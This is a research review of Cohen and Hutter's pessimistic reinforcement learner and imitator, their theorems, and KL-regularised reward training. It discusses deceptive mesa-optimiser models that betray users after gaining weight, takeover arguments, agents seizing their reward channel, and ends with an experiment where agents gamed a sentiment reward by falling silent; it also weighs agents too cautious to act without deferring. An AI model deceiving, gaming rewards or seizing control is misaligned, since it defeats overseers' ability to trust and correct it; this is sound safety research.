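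Most later methods use a ball, the set of all models within some distance of one reference model. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a ball does not let the user control exactly which alternatives count as plausible, and uses a chosen finite set of models instead. The top set is also finite, but the agent's posterior determines its members.

Cohen and Hutter have a different objection to the robust methods, which need approximately correct probabilities for every state, including the disastrous ones. An agent that has to learn those probabilities must visit the states it is supposed to avoid. The precedent theorem needs no data about the disaster, because the agent's caution comes from its prior.

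### Stronger guarantees in smaller worlds

The closest earlier result with a mentor is a regret bound in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019). The paper considers finitely many hypotheses, each covering both the mentor and a world with finitely many states. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability.

Kosoy's agent uses a form of Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If any hypothesis does not, the action might be a trap, and the agent defers to the mentor. It also discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold, since otherwise a single very unlikely hypothesis could block an action forever. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses its top set for the same purpose.

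Regret here is measured from the first step, so falling into a trap counts in full. Kosoy proves that the regret goes to zero in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as the agent becomes more far-sighted. Moving from $\gamma = 0.99$ to $\gamma = 0.999999$ reduces the bound by a factor of ten. The number of requests grows only about tenfold, although the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer.

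Kosoy's guarantee is stronger than matching the mentor. A mentor who makes the best move 1% of the time and a safe but useless one otherwise earns very little, and Cohen and Hutter guarantee no more than that. Kosoy's agent would learn to do nearly as well as possible. But Kosoy's result depends on the lists of states and hypotheses being finite, and on the mentor never making a fatal mistake. Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee allows any countable set of world-models and any mentor whose policy is on the agent's list.

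Plaut and colleagues later removed the limit on the number of states. Their agent has no model of the world. It asks for help when the current state is not similar enough to states in which it has already seen the mentor act. Its number of requests and its total shortfall compared with the mentor starting from the same state both grow more slowly than the number of steps. These results depend mainly on the assumption that what is right in one state is roughly right in similar ones, and someone has to supply the measure of similarity.

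Learning can also be extremely slow when it takes many numbers to describe a state. With $n$ numbers, the bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. If $n$ is 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps. Still, the bound gives a rate of learning, which Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not.

### Is a safe agent still useful?

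Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented under Cohen's post that if $\beta$ is high enough for people to be confident that the agent is safe, the agent may always defer. He compared the proposal to penalties on an agent's impact on the world, which face a similar difficulty. A method that uses no information about what people value may be unable to rule out every catastrophe while leaving the agent useful enough to compete with other kinds of AI.

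Taken literally, constant deferral contradicts the theorem, because the probability of asking goes to zero for any fixed $\beta$ below 1. The agent can also dismiss some false warnings quickly. Suppose the true model and a false one start with equal weight, and each observation is twice as probable under the true one. Even with $1-\beta$ at $9 \times 10^{-12}$, the false model leaves the top set after 37 observations. But some warnings can be tested only by an untried action, so no observation contradicts them until the mentor tries it, and the agent has to wait.

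Shah's objection still applies in this form. The theorem sets no limit on how long the agent keeps asking, and Cohen concedes in his post that at a safe level of pessimism the agent might never become much better than a person. The argument about overlooked patterns doesn't help, since it concerns patterns that are 99% certain. With eleven nines, the agent can rely only on patterns it doubts by less than about one part in a hundred billion. No theorem gives a value of $\beta$ that makes the agent both safe and more capable than its mentor.

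The agent also avoids good novelty, since the theorem applies equally to a first catastrophe and a first cure. In the coin-flip example, a run of 60 heads is harmless and profitable, but the mentor will almost certainly never produce one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably stop such a run before it reaches 60.

Every action is unprecedented under some description, if only because nobody has acted at this exact step before, so unlimited caution would stop the agent altogether. The caution is limited because the models' weights add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.98$, a weight of 0.02 or more guarantees a model a place in the top set, and at most 50 models can have that much weight. Under a simplicity prior, these tend to be the simpler warnings. The mentor can also set a precedent, after which the agent may judge the action on its results. But that makes the mentor the source of every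 important innovation, and if the mentor sets a bad precedent, the agent loses its protection against repeating it.

All the guarantees require the true environment to be among the world-models. Cohen and Hutter point out that a class containing all computable worlds makes this assumption harmless. Their argument works for an idealised agent in a world simpler to compute than the agent itself. It fails, as it does for AIXI, if the world contains other agents of the same kind, and it doesn't help a practical agent with a small set of models. If the true environment is not among the models, no model is an exact copy of it with a warning attached, and the proof lacks the model it needs in the top set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) addresses this problem with hypotheses that allow a range of probabilities for each outcome, so a hypothesis can be right without describing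 the world exactly.

A last objection is that this agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. Suppose a fire has started, and people will die unless the agent does something it has never done, such as breaking a window. Suppose also that breaking the window has the values of the novel action in the table, and that doing nothing is now worth 0.05 in every model instead of 0.6. AIXI breaks the window, but the pessimist with $\beta = 0.98$ does nothing, because 0.05 is better than the worst case of 0 for breaking the window.

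But an emergency also makes the agent more likely to ask for help. If it is sure that the mentor would break the window, its chance of deferring rises from about 14% to about 41% per step, which leaves about a 7% chance that it still hasn't asked after five steps. If doing nothing were worth 0 in some model of the top set, it would ask at once. So the agent can respond to an emergency by deferring, but this helps only if the mentor is there to answer, knows what to do, and can do it before the fire spreads.

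## The pessimistic imitation learner, 2021 to 2022

The pessimistic reinforcement learner still maximises reward, so its caution has to outweigh whatever it could gain by seizing that reward. An imitation learner has no reward to seize and simply does what it predicts a trusted person or policy, called the demonstrator, would do next. In the example of the box and the camera, it would hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera only if it expected the demonstrator to do so.

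Errors compound in imitation learning because each one changes every later situation. A program that learns to drive from somebody who never leaves the middle of the lane has no examples of how to steer back, so if it once drifts towards the verge, it may drift further. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. If a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per action in the situations the demonstrator meets, the basic limit on its errors over an episode of $T$ steps is $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

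Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that all earlier theory assumed the learner could start again. A driving program can start again if it gets a new car after every crash, but a program that imitates a sales representative can't restart a client relationship after a bad email. Nor could anyone simulate clients accurately enough to train it beforehand. Their imitator therefore works in a world that never resets. It keeps learning while it acts, and when it is unsure, the demonstrator chooses the action.

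### Acting on what the models agree on

The imitator has a finite or countable list of demonstrator models, each a policy with a prior weight. For example, the list could contain all linear-time programs, with more weight on shorter ones. The imitator updates these weights only on steps when the demonstrator acts, because the imitator's own actions are not evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

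At each step it ranks the models by posterior weight as $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ and puts the $n$-th model in the top set $\Pi_t^\alpha$ if

$$w(\pi_n \mid h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h_{<t}).$$

A model qualifies for the top set only if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, so at most $1/\alpha$ models can qualify. The 2020 agent instead filled its top set up to a total weight $\beta$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious.

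The imitator then takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and queries the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over:

$$\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_t^\alpha} \pi(a \mid h_{<t}), \qquad \theta_t = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}).$$

Suppose there are two models and two actions, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| | Posterior weight | Action a | Action b |
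|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imitator's own action | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The second model has a fifth of the combined weight, so it is in the top set. The minimum probability is 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b, which leaves 0.2 for a query. If the first model is true, the demonstrator chooses b in 30% of queries, so the total probability of b is $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$.

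With $\alpha = 0.3$, the second model no longer qualifies. The imitator uses only the first model, acts with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and never queries. If the second model is the true one, the imitator never corrects its error, because it learns only from queries.

### Five theorems

The theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy $\pi^d$ is on the list, an assumption known as realisability. Let $w$ be its prior weight and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, and define

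$$s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Theorem 1 limits the querying. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s.$$

The proof starts from the result that the weighted average of the most probable models' predictions converges to the truth. A model with at least a share $\alpha$ of that average can't stay wrong without pulling the average away from the truth, so all models in the top set come to agree, and the sum of their squared disagreements is finite. But this holds for data the learner sees, and the imitator sees the demonstrator act only with probability $\theta_t$. Because of this extra factor, the finite sum is of cubes instead of squares.

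The imitator may go on querying forever, but ever more rarely. The expected number of queries in the first $t$ steps is at most $s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}$, so a lifetime a thousand times as long raises the limit only a hundredfold. (The paper's sketch of a later proof gives the growth as $t^2$, which must be a slip, since $t$ probabilities cannot add up to more than $t$.)

By Theorem 2, the event $E$ that the true policy is in the top set at every step has probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The proof applies the previous section's argument about the gambler's money to the true policy's weight. In the example, if the second model is true, $\alpha = 0.1$ guarantees $E$ only with probability at least one half. A 99% guarantee requires $\alpha = 0.002$.

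Theorem 3 states that the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's. If $\alpha < w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Big(\sum_a \big|\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}) - \pi^d(a \mid h_{<t})\big|\Big)^3 \,\middle|\, E\right] \le \frac{s}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

When the true policy is in the top set, the minimum over that set never exceeds the true probability. The imitator's total shortfall then equals the probability of a query, so the result follows from Theorem 1.

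Small differences between the imitator's actions and the demonstrator's can add up to a different course of events, so the remaining two theorems compare whole histories. They need a further condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment and the demonstrator must not react to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an earlier action. A client who replies differently on learning that a program sent the email would break this condition.

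Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence of the imitator's histories from the demonstrator's over the first $t$ steps. Given $E$ and $\alpha < w$, it is at most

$$\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2} - \ln(1-\alpha/w).$$

The divergence per step therefore goes to zero. Because of its direction, the divergence is large when the imitator does what the demonstrator would almost never do, but the imitator may still leave out things the demonstrator would have done.

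Theorem 5 is the main result. Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, such as a disaster, and let $P_d(B)$ be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Then the probability $P_i$ that the imitator's history satisfies both $B$ and $E$ is bounded by

$$P_i(B \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln \dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_d(B)} - 3 \ln\ln\!\left(1 + \dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3\,P_d(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

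The bound goes to zero as $P_d(B)$ does. It doesn't cover the case where the true policy has dropped out of the top set, so a bound on the probability of $B$ itself must add another $\alpha/w$.

The proof compares the two probabilities one step at a time. While the true policy is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes an action by itself is at most the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Queries add $\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's probability, so the total is at most $1+\theta_t$ times that probability, as with action b above, where 0.36 is 1.2 times 0.3. Over many steps these factors multiply, but they shrink towards 1 as queries become rarer.

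The last difficulty is that Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and a disaster might happen in just those histories where querying goes on unusually long. If $B$ and $E$ together have probability $p$, the expected sum of cubed query probabilities in those histories could be as high as $s/p$. Allowing for this gives

$$p\,e^{-(t^2 s/p)^{1/3}} \le P_d(B),$$

and solving for $p$ gives the theorem. The allowance is expensive. The bound falls only with the cube of the logarithm of $1/P_d(B)$, so making a disaster a thousand times less likely under the demonstrator may hardly change it.

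### How much protection the bounds give

In the two-model example with $\alpha = 0.002$ and the second model true, $s$ is about 33 billion, so the limit on the number of queries exceeds the number of steps until about step 33 billion. A query probability never exceeds 1, so each factor in the proof of Theorem 5 is at most 2, and the imitator's probability of a disaster within $t$ steps is at most $2^t$ times the demonstrator's. For a target of 1%, Theorem 5 improves on this crude bound only after about ten trillion steps.

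The bounds also worsen quickly as the true policy becomes less probable. Since $\alpha$ has to be below $w$, halving both multiplies $s$ by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. As with the 2020 pessimist, an initial period in which the demonstrator acts alone helps if many wrong models soon make bad predictions, but helps little if each wrong model errs at only one step, because then each step removes only one model.

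The guarantee is much stronger for actions the demonstrator would never take. If the true policy gives an action probability 0, the minimum is also 0, so the imitator can take that action only if the true policy has left the top set. The probability that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most $\alpha/w$, so this one bound covers all such actions together. The 2020 precedent theorem needed a separate allowance for each event.

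At any single step, the imitator is also unlikely to take actions that the demonstrator takes very rarely. If the demonstrator would press a button with probability one in a billion, the imitator presses it with probability at most two in a billion, as long as $E$ holds. The corresponding corollary for the pessimistic reinforcement learner offered no protection against such rare actions.

### The fussy clients of a travel agency

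Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of an expensive travel agency. For each request, she tells her restaurant team whether the place should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a look that suits Instagram. She decides by intuition, and her answers vary from night to night. For each client and feature, the probability that she says yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With twelve such probabilities, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator.

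Clients leave if the recommendations stop suiting them, so mistakes are permanent, as in the real business. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant has none. Otherwise, a client quits when some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the correct set.

With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator needed 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. A client wants a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of the requests without a query.

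The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. In one run, the most probable model assigned probability 0.222 to one combination of features for the second client. Other models in the top set assigned it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, so the imitator chose it with probability 0.111, the lowest of these values, and left the rest to queries.

If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 2 bounds the chance of ever losing the true model at about five in a billion. Theorem 1 is far less informative here, because its limit $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The imitator did much better than its theorems guarantee, but the list of models in this problem was short and certain to contain the true one.

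### Compared with AIXI and the pessimistic reinforcement learner

| | AIXI | Pessimistic reinforcement learner | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it models | The world | The world and the mentor | The demonstrator |
| What it minimises | Nothing; it maximises average value over all models | A plan's value, over the top world-models, before choosing the best plan | Each action's probability, over the top demonstrator models |
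| What is guaranteed | The highest expected reward under its prior | Value at least matching the mentor's in the limit; probably never the first to cause a chosen event | Limits on queries and errors over its whole lifetime; events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely |

The imitator doesn't have to learn how the world works, so its theorems don't assume that the world is computable. It also needs no experience of disasters, or even a concept of them. But it can't do better than the demonstrator. In the coin-flip example, it would keep flipping a fair coin, while the pessimistic reinforcement learner comes to favour heads.

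In another respect, the imitator is less cautious than the pessimistic reinforcement learner. In the fire example, if all the imitator's models predict that the demonstrator would break the window, the imitator can break it without asking, even if nobody has ever broken one before.

### Does it solve inner alignment?

Cohen and his co-authors first presented the work in February 2021, in a forum post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had introduced the term "inner alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Machine-learning developers specify an objective and let an algorithm search for a model that does well on it. That model may itself be an optimiser, a "mesa-optimiser", that pursues a goal different from the training objective. Inner alignment is the problem of preventing this.

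The danger for the imitator is that one of its demonstrator models could be a deceptive program containing an agent with plans of its own. Such a program could predict the demonstrator correctly for years, gain weight, and then make a false prediction when acting on it would serve those plans. The post claims that the imitator limits what such a program can achieve, but not that mesa-optimisers will be easy to eliminate in practice.

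Suppose the deceptive model has a weight of 0.9, the true one has 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. On the day their predictions diverge, the deceptive model assigns probability 1 to the demonstrator sending a harmful email, and the true model assigns probability 1 to her sending a harmless one. The minimum is 0 for both emails, so the imitator asks the demonstrator. She sends the harmless one, which reduces the deceptive model's weight to 0. A single query would have been enough even if the deceptive model had started with a million times the weight of the true one, provided that $\alpha$ was low enough to keep the true model in the top set.

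The number of queries the learner makes grows with the number of deceptive models. In the comments under the post, one critic imagined $N$ equally weighted hypotheses. Only one is true, and each of the others raises a false alarm or betrays the user at a different moment. The learner has to query at nearly every such moment, so the number of queries grows like one over the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If it takes a trillion bits to describe the demonstrator, one over that weight is 2 to the power of a trillion.

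Cohen accepted the worst case and admitted that his proven bound was even worse, but he thought it preposterous that the real world would behave this way. He argued that if the imitator first sees a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that started with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. As long as each observation keeps halving the number of these rivals, a true model that takes a trillion bits to specify needs on the order of a trillion observations to overtake them. The critic replied that a theorem should then cover this phase, because it eliminates most of the rivals.

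Another participant sketched an algorithm for the simpler case of a deterministic demonstrator and two actions. It assumes that the deceptive models have a combined prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and that the true model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$. The learner acts if the models predicting one action outweigh the others by more than $\varepsilon$, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator. Early queries each remove about half the remaining weight, and later ones each remove at least one model, so the learner makes roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$ queries in total.

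The critic agreed that this settled the deterministic case, but thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more, since among models of a trillion bits, the shortest deceptive one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the shortest honest one. Cohen expected the opposite, arguing that a deceptive model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to lie. Removing the second part should then leave a simpler, honest model. But a subroutine can be longer than the program that runs it, because a short program may generate a long one and then run it. Nobody in the exchange could say which kind of model is shorter, and the practical value of the imitator depends heavily on the answer.

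A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, who had coined the term, raised a different objection. He at first thought the paper avoided the problem by assuming that the learner is a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may themselves be optimisers. Vanessa Kosoy added that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is progress. The critic withdrew his objection and became more enthusiastic about the research, but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

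Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts one network step by step and doesn't produce a ranked list of alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. This idea has some experimental support. According to Cohen and colleagues, Menda and co-workers found in 2019 that an imitator was more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator whenever an ensemble of networks disagreed. But networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If all of them are deceptive and act against the user at the same moment, they will agree, and the imitator won't defer to the demonstrator. Running many large networks would also multiply the computation needed for every action.

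Realisability is easier to satisfy here than for AIXI, whose list cannot include a world that contains AIXI itself. An imitator only has to be able to represent the demonstrator, and it can be a larger program than the demonstrator. But Cohen and colleagues concede that no practical list will contain an exact model of a person. They think the imitator would plausibly be safe if the best approximation on the list rarely caused bad events, but they have no proof. If the top set contains no true model, the theorems do not rule out agreement among the deceptive models.

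The title of the forum post was therefore too strong. The paper solves the problem only for an ideal Bayesian learner whose list contains the demonstrator, and that learner may need more queries than is practical.

### Would an advanced imitator cause human extinction?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, *AI Magazine*, November 2025) defends imitation more broadly. It covers any sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans, including neural networks without a top set or a rule for queries.

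The main argument is that a system that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Advanced imitators should be good at imitation, so anyone who expects them to cause extinction needs a careful argument for it. Cohen and Hutter examine six attempts at such an argument and find that most rely on some part of the imitator taking over the whole.

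Yudkowsky supplied two of these. In 2008 he argued that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that the part of the predictor making those decisions, whose goal is accuracy, might seize the world's resources to pursue it. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would need beliefs about what its choices affect. Everything it has observed fits a simple model in which its choices affect only the current computation. A model in which they also affect the Earth is more complex and explains nothing more, since only accuracy on the current prediction counts. The part may know a great deal about the Earth, because that knowledge helps it predict people, without believing that it can act there.

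Yudkowsky's second argument, from 2023, is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which would discover that power helps it achieve its goals. But making a plan doesn't mean carrying it out. A planner can list the emails needed to get a computer built without sending any of them, and the imitator needs the list only to predict what a person would write. It also has to simulate only human planning, which is decent but a bit lazy and doesn't use every available resource.

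Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor that weighs many hypotheses might consider one in which intelligent beings in another universe broadcast the data it is trying to predict. They would do this to insert a false prediction at a critical moment and influence our world. Christiano considers this argument only possibly correct. Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would have to pick our world out of all those worth influencing, and then pick the right place in it to copy data from. A hypothesis that selects a world and a place in the same way, but leaves out the beings, is simpler and fits the data equally well.

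David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would". An imitator that adopted the simpler description could pursue a goal to extremes that no human would. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough people, such as the makers of ever smaller computer chips, don't take over the world to ensure success, so the data distinguish the two descriptions. A model that switched from human to optimal behaviour in a few special contexts would also be more complicated than one that always predicted human behaviour.

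In a 2022 story, Gwern Branwen imagined that an AI might conclude from its text that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence, and act the part. He presented this as plausible enough to discuss, but not as likely. The reply is that an imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a working plan for taking over the world.

The last argument adapts *Risks from Learned Optimization* to imitators. A network might come to contain an agent that imitates people during training, so that training doesn't change its goals, and then pursues those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learners. They also doubt that the agent could protect itself. As long as it behaves, it only approves the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, which takes no ability, so training should gradually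 put the agent's parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built, and the agent and the imitating part may share parameters.

The replies about Branwen's story and Yudkowsky's planner are stronger than the others because they point out a missing step in the argument. The replies about Christiano's beings and the agent's beliefs compare how complex different models are, which nobody can measure. The 2021 debate left the same question open.

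The main argument also has a weakness. No human has gained total control over humanity, but no human has been able to, so there are no data on how people would act with unlimited power. Many people have sought as much power as they could get, and an accurate imitation of a person who suddenly had the means to rule everyone might well use them. Cohen and Hutter's second premise, that few people would accept extinction, is more convincing, since extinction would kill their own families. But this premise is also an extrapolation, and it does not rule out tyranny.

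The argument is therefore most persuasive when the imitator is about as capable as a person, because its safety then comes partly from its limited power. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) identifies the opposite case, AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities, as a danger. Developers could come close to creating such AIs by running many copies of an imitator at high speed, even if each copy behaved like an ordinary person.

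They could also go on training the imitator towards some other objective. A program that learned a maze game from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if further training rewarded only points. Current language models are trained this way. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the leading ones as reinforcement learners whose training keeps them close to a purely predictive model. They propose replacing that predictive model with the pessimistic imitator.

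## Reward maximisation held close to an imitator, 2024 to 2025

Developers first train a language model to imitate human text by predicting it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They often train it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer. That reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so they commonly add a penalty for behaving differently from the original imitator. Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that this penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the imitator is Bayesian.

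### How the penalty works

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ produces an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, and training maximises the average over prompts of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, also called the base policy, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Developers have often already trained this model to copy example answers. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward network.

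Training programs usually estimate the penalty token by token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the base policy gives it 0.005, the difference between the logarithms is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). With $\lambda = 0.1$, that token reduces the reward by 0.46.

The penalty falls most heavily on actions to which the base policy gives almost no probability. Cohen and colleagues sum up the intention as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". They also show that total variation distance, a more obvious measure, would be worse. It adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, so moving 1% of the probability to a disastrous plan hardly changes it, even if the base policy would never carry out that plan. Under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely than under the base policy, even if the base policy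 is the trusted person's own.

Practice varies more than the paper's description of leading models suggests. For example, the experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) leave out the penalty by default.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Developers want the agent to stay close to the people the base policy imitates, but the penalty measures only the agent's distance from the base policy. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, an agent can be close to the base policy without being close to those people.

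Suppose a demonstrator never presses a certain button. A Bayesian imitator puts a weight of 0.98 on the true model of her and 0.02 on a model in which she presses it half the time, so it gives pressing a probability of 0.01. The imitation is good, since the KL divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because she would never press it. Even an agent that copied the imitator exactly, with zero divergence from it, would have an infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

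If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart, but KL divergence has no such rule. The usual training of an imitator makes this problem hard to notice, because it heavily penalises the imitator for assigning zero probability to something the demonstrator does, but only lightly for leaving some probability on things she never does.

On its own, the imitator would press the button one time in a hundred. The agent does more damage because it searches everything the imitator might do and picks whatever brings the most reward.

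### Why switching to reward-seeking costs little

Theorem 1 shows that further departures from the base policy can add less KL divergence than the 4.6 nats for one press, so a divergence of that size for one press may not be a deterrent. The base policy in the theorem is Solomonoff's mixture $\xi$, applied to the demonstrator's past actions. The agent also uses $\xi$ to predict the world, and it has a KL budget, a limit on its total divergence from the base policy up to some final step.

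Suppose an unprecedented event $E$ has just happened. Any program that describes a demonstrator can be modified to behave as before until $E$ and run a reward maximiser afterwards. The modified program is longer by the bits needed to describe $E$, the reward function and a target value for the maximiser to reach, plus some fixed instructions. If that comes to 50 bits, the modified program starts with at least $2^{-50}$ times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until $E$, so no amount of data from before $E$ changes this ratio.

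One can modify every program on the list in this way. The original weights add up to 1, so the modified programs have a combined weight of at least $2^{-50}$ when $E$ happens. From then on, they all predict the same reward-seeking behaviour, so the mixture gives any course of action at least $2^{-50}$ times the probability that the maximiser gives it. Switching to the maximiser therefore adds at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats, of KL divergence from the mixture.

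In general, for any value $v$ below the highest achievable one, some policy $\pi$ has a value above $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \xi) < \big[\,d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h_{<t}))\,\big]\ln 2,$$

where $U$ is the function the agent maximises, $\xi(h_{<t})$ is the probability of the history so far, and $d$ is a constant.

The preprint divides the sum by $\log 2$, but converting program lengths from bits to nats requires multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the printed limit in the example is 72 nats, about twice what the proof establishes, so the theorem is still true but weaker than it could be.

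The last term is small even though the probability of a long history has many digits, because the proof can use a round number close to it. If the history has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, stating the exponent takes about 20 bits, plus a few for precision and punctuation. The reward function can be short too. If the agent receives its reward as part of its observations, $U$ can just add up the rewards, however complicated the process that produces them.

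The limit covers everything the agent does after the event and, apart from the bits needed to state the final step, is the same for a hundred further steps as for a billion. With a penalty in place of a budget, the agent weighs the same one-off penalty against a gain that grows with each step. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty for 35 nats is 3.5 units of reward, which an extra 0.01 per step offsets after 350 steps. An agent might get near-maximal reward by seizing control of its reward channel.

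If nothing unprecedented has happened yet, the agent can wait until something does. The total divergence is the divergence up to some step plus the expected divergence afterwards. Exact imitation adds no divergence, so the agent can behave like the demonstrator for years and still have its whole divergence budget when the event comes.

The 2020 precedent theorem uses almost the same construction, but its modified model deters a pessimist from causing $E$. Here the modified models predict that the demonstrator will start to seek reward after $E$, and the agent exploits these predictions to seek reward while staying close to the imitator.

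### Why more data barely helps

By Proposition 2, an imitator will never have seen every simple event, however much experience it has. At any step, one of the unprecedented events still to come has the shortest description. As experience accumulates, the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof needs only a count of time steps. "It is now step $T$" is an event that has never happened before, and some very large values of $T$ have short descriptions. The proposition alone does not establish how soon such a step will arrive, but powers of two give an idea. After a billion steps, the next power of two is $2^{30}$, about 7% further on, and stating the exponent 30 takes about five bits. After a billion billion steps, the next is $2^{60}$, whose exponent takes about six bits. A billion times as much experience therefore lengthens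 this part of the description by about one bit.

A real agent would probably encounter a less artificial kind of novelty first. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training sets. They conclude that developers who want a base policy for a goal-directed agent should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation.

No computer can run the imitator in these results. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of the negative results, though they regard Solomonoff induction as a formal version of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning. If so, better predictors might come closer to having the same problem. A neural network could also be less open-minded than $\xi$ in a way that avoids the problem, but nobody has shown how to arrange that.

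### A teacher who stops talking

To look for the same pattern in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model writes the student's. After each student reply, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, rates the reply. An episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. The base policy for the KL limit is Mixtral.

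The usual per-token penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built the limit into the policy, which takes the episode's remaining budget as input and sets how much of it to use on the next token. They raised the limit gradually during the first half of training to its final value of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

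They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the latter because its agent had learned to collect much less reward than the others, which left six. Discarding it makes sense for a claim about well-optimised agents, but the results then give little evidence of how often training produces one.

The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher's line is empty, the student tends to leave the next one empty too, and DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silence also takes few tokens. If a friendly exchange earned the full reward of 1 but took 40 tokens, and a silent one took 8, five silent exchanges would fit in the same space and earn 2.5 in total.

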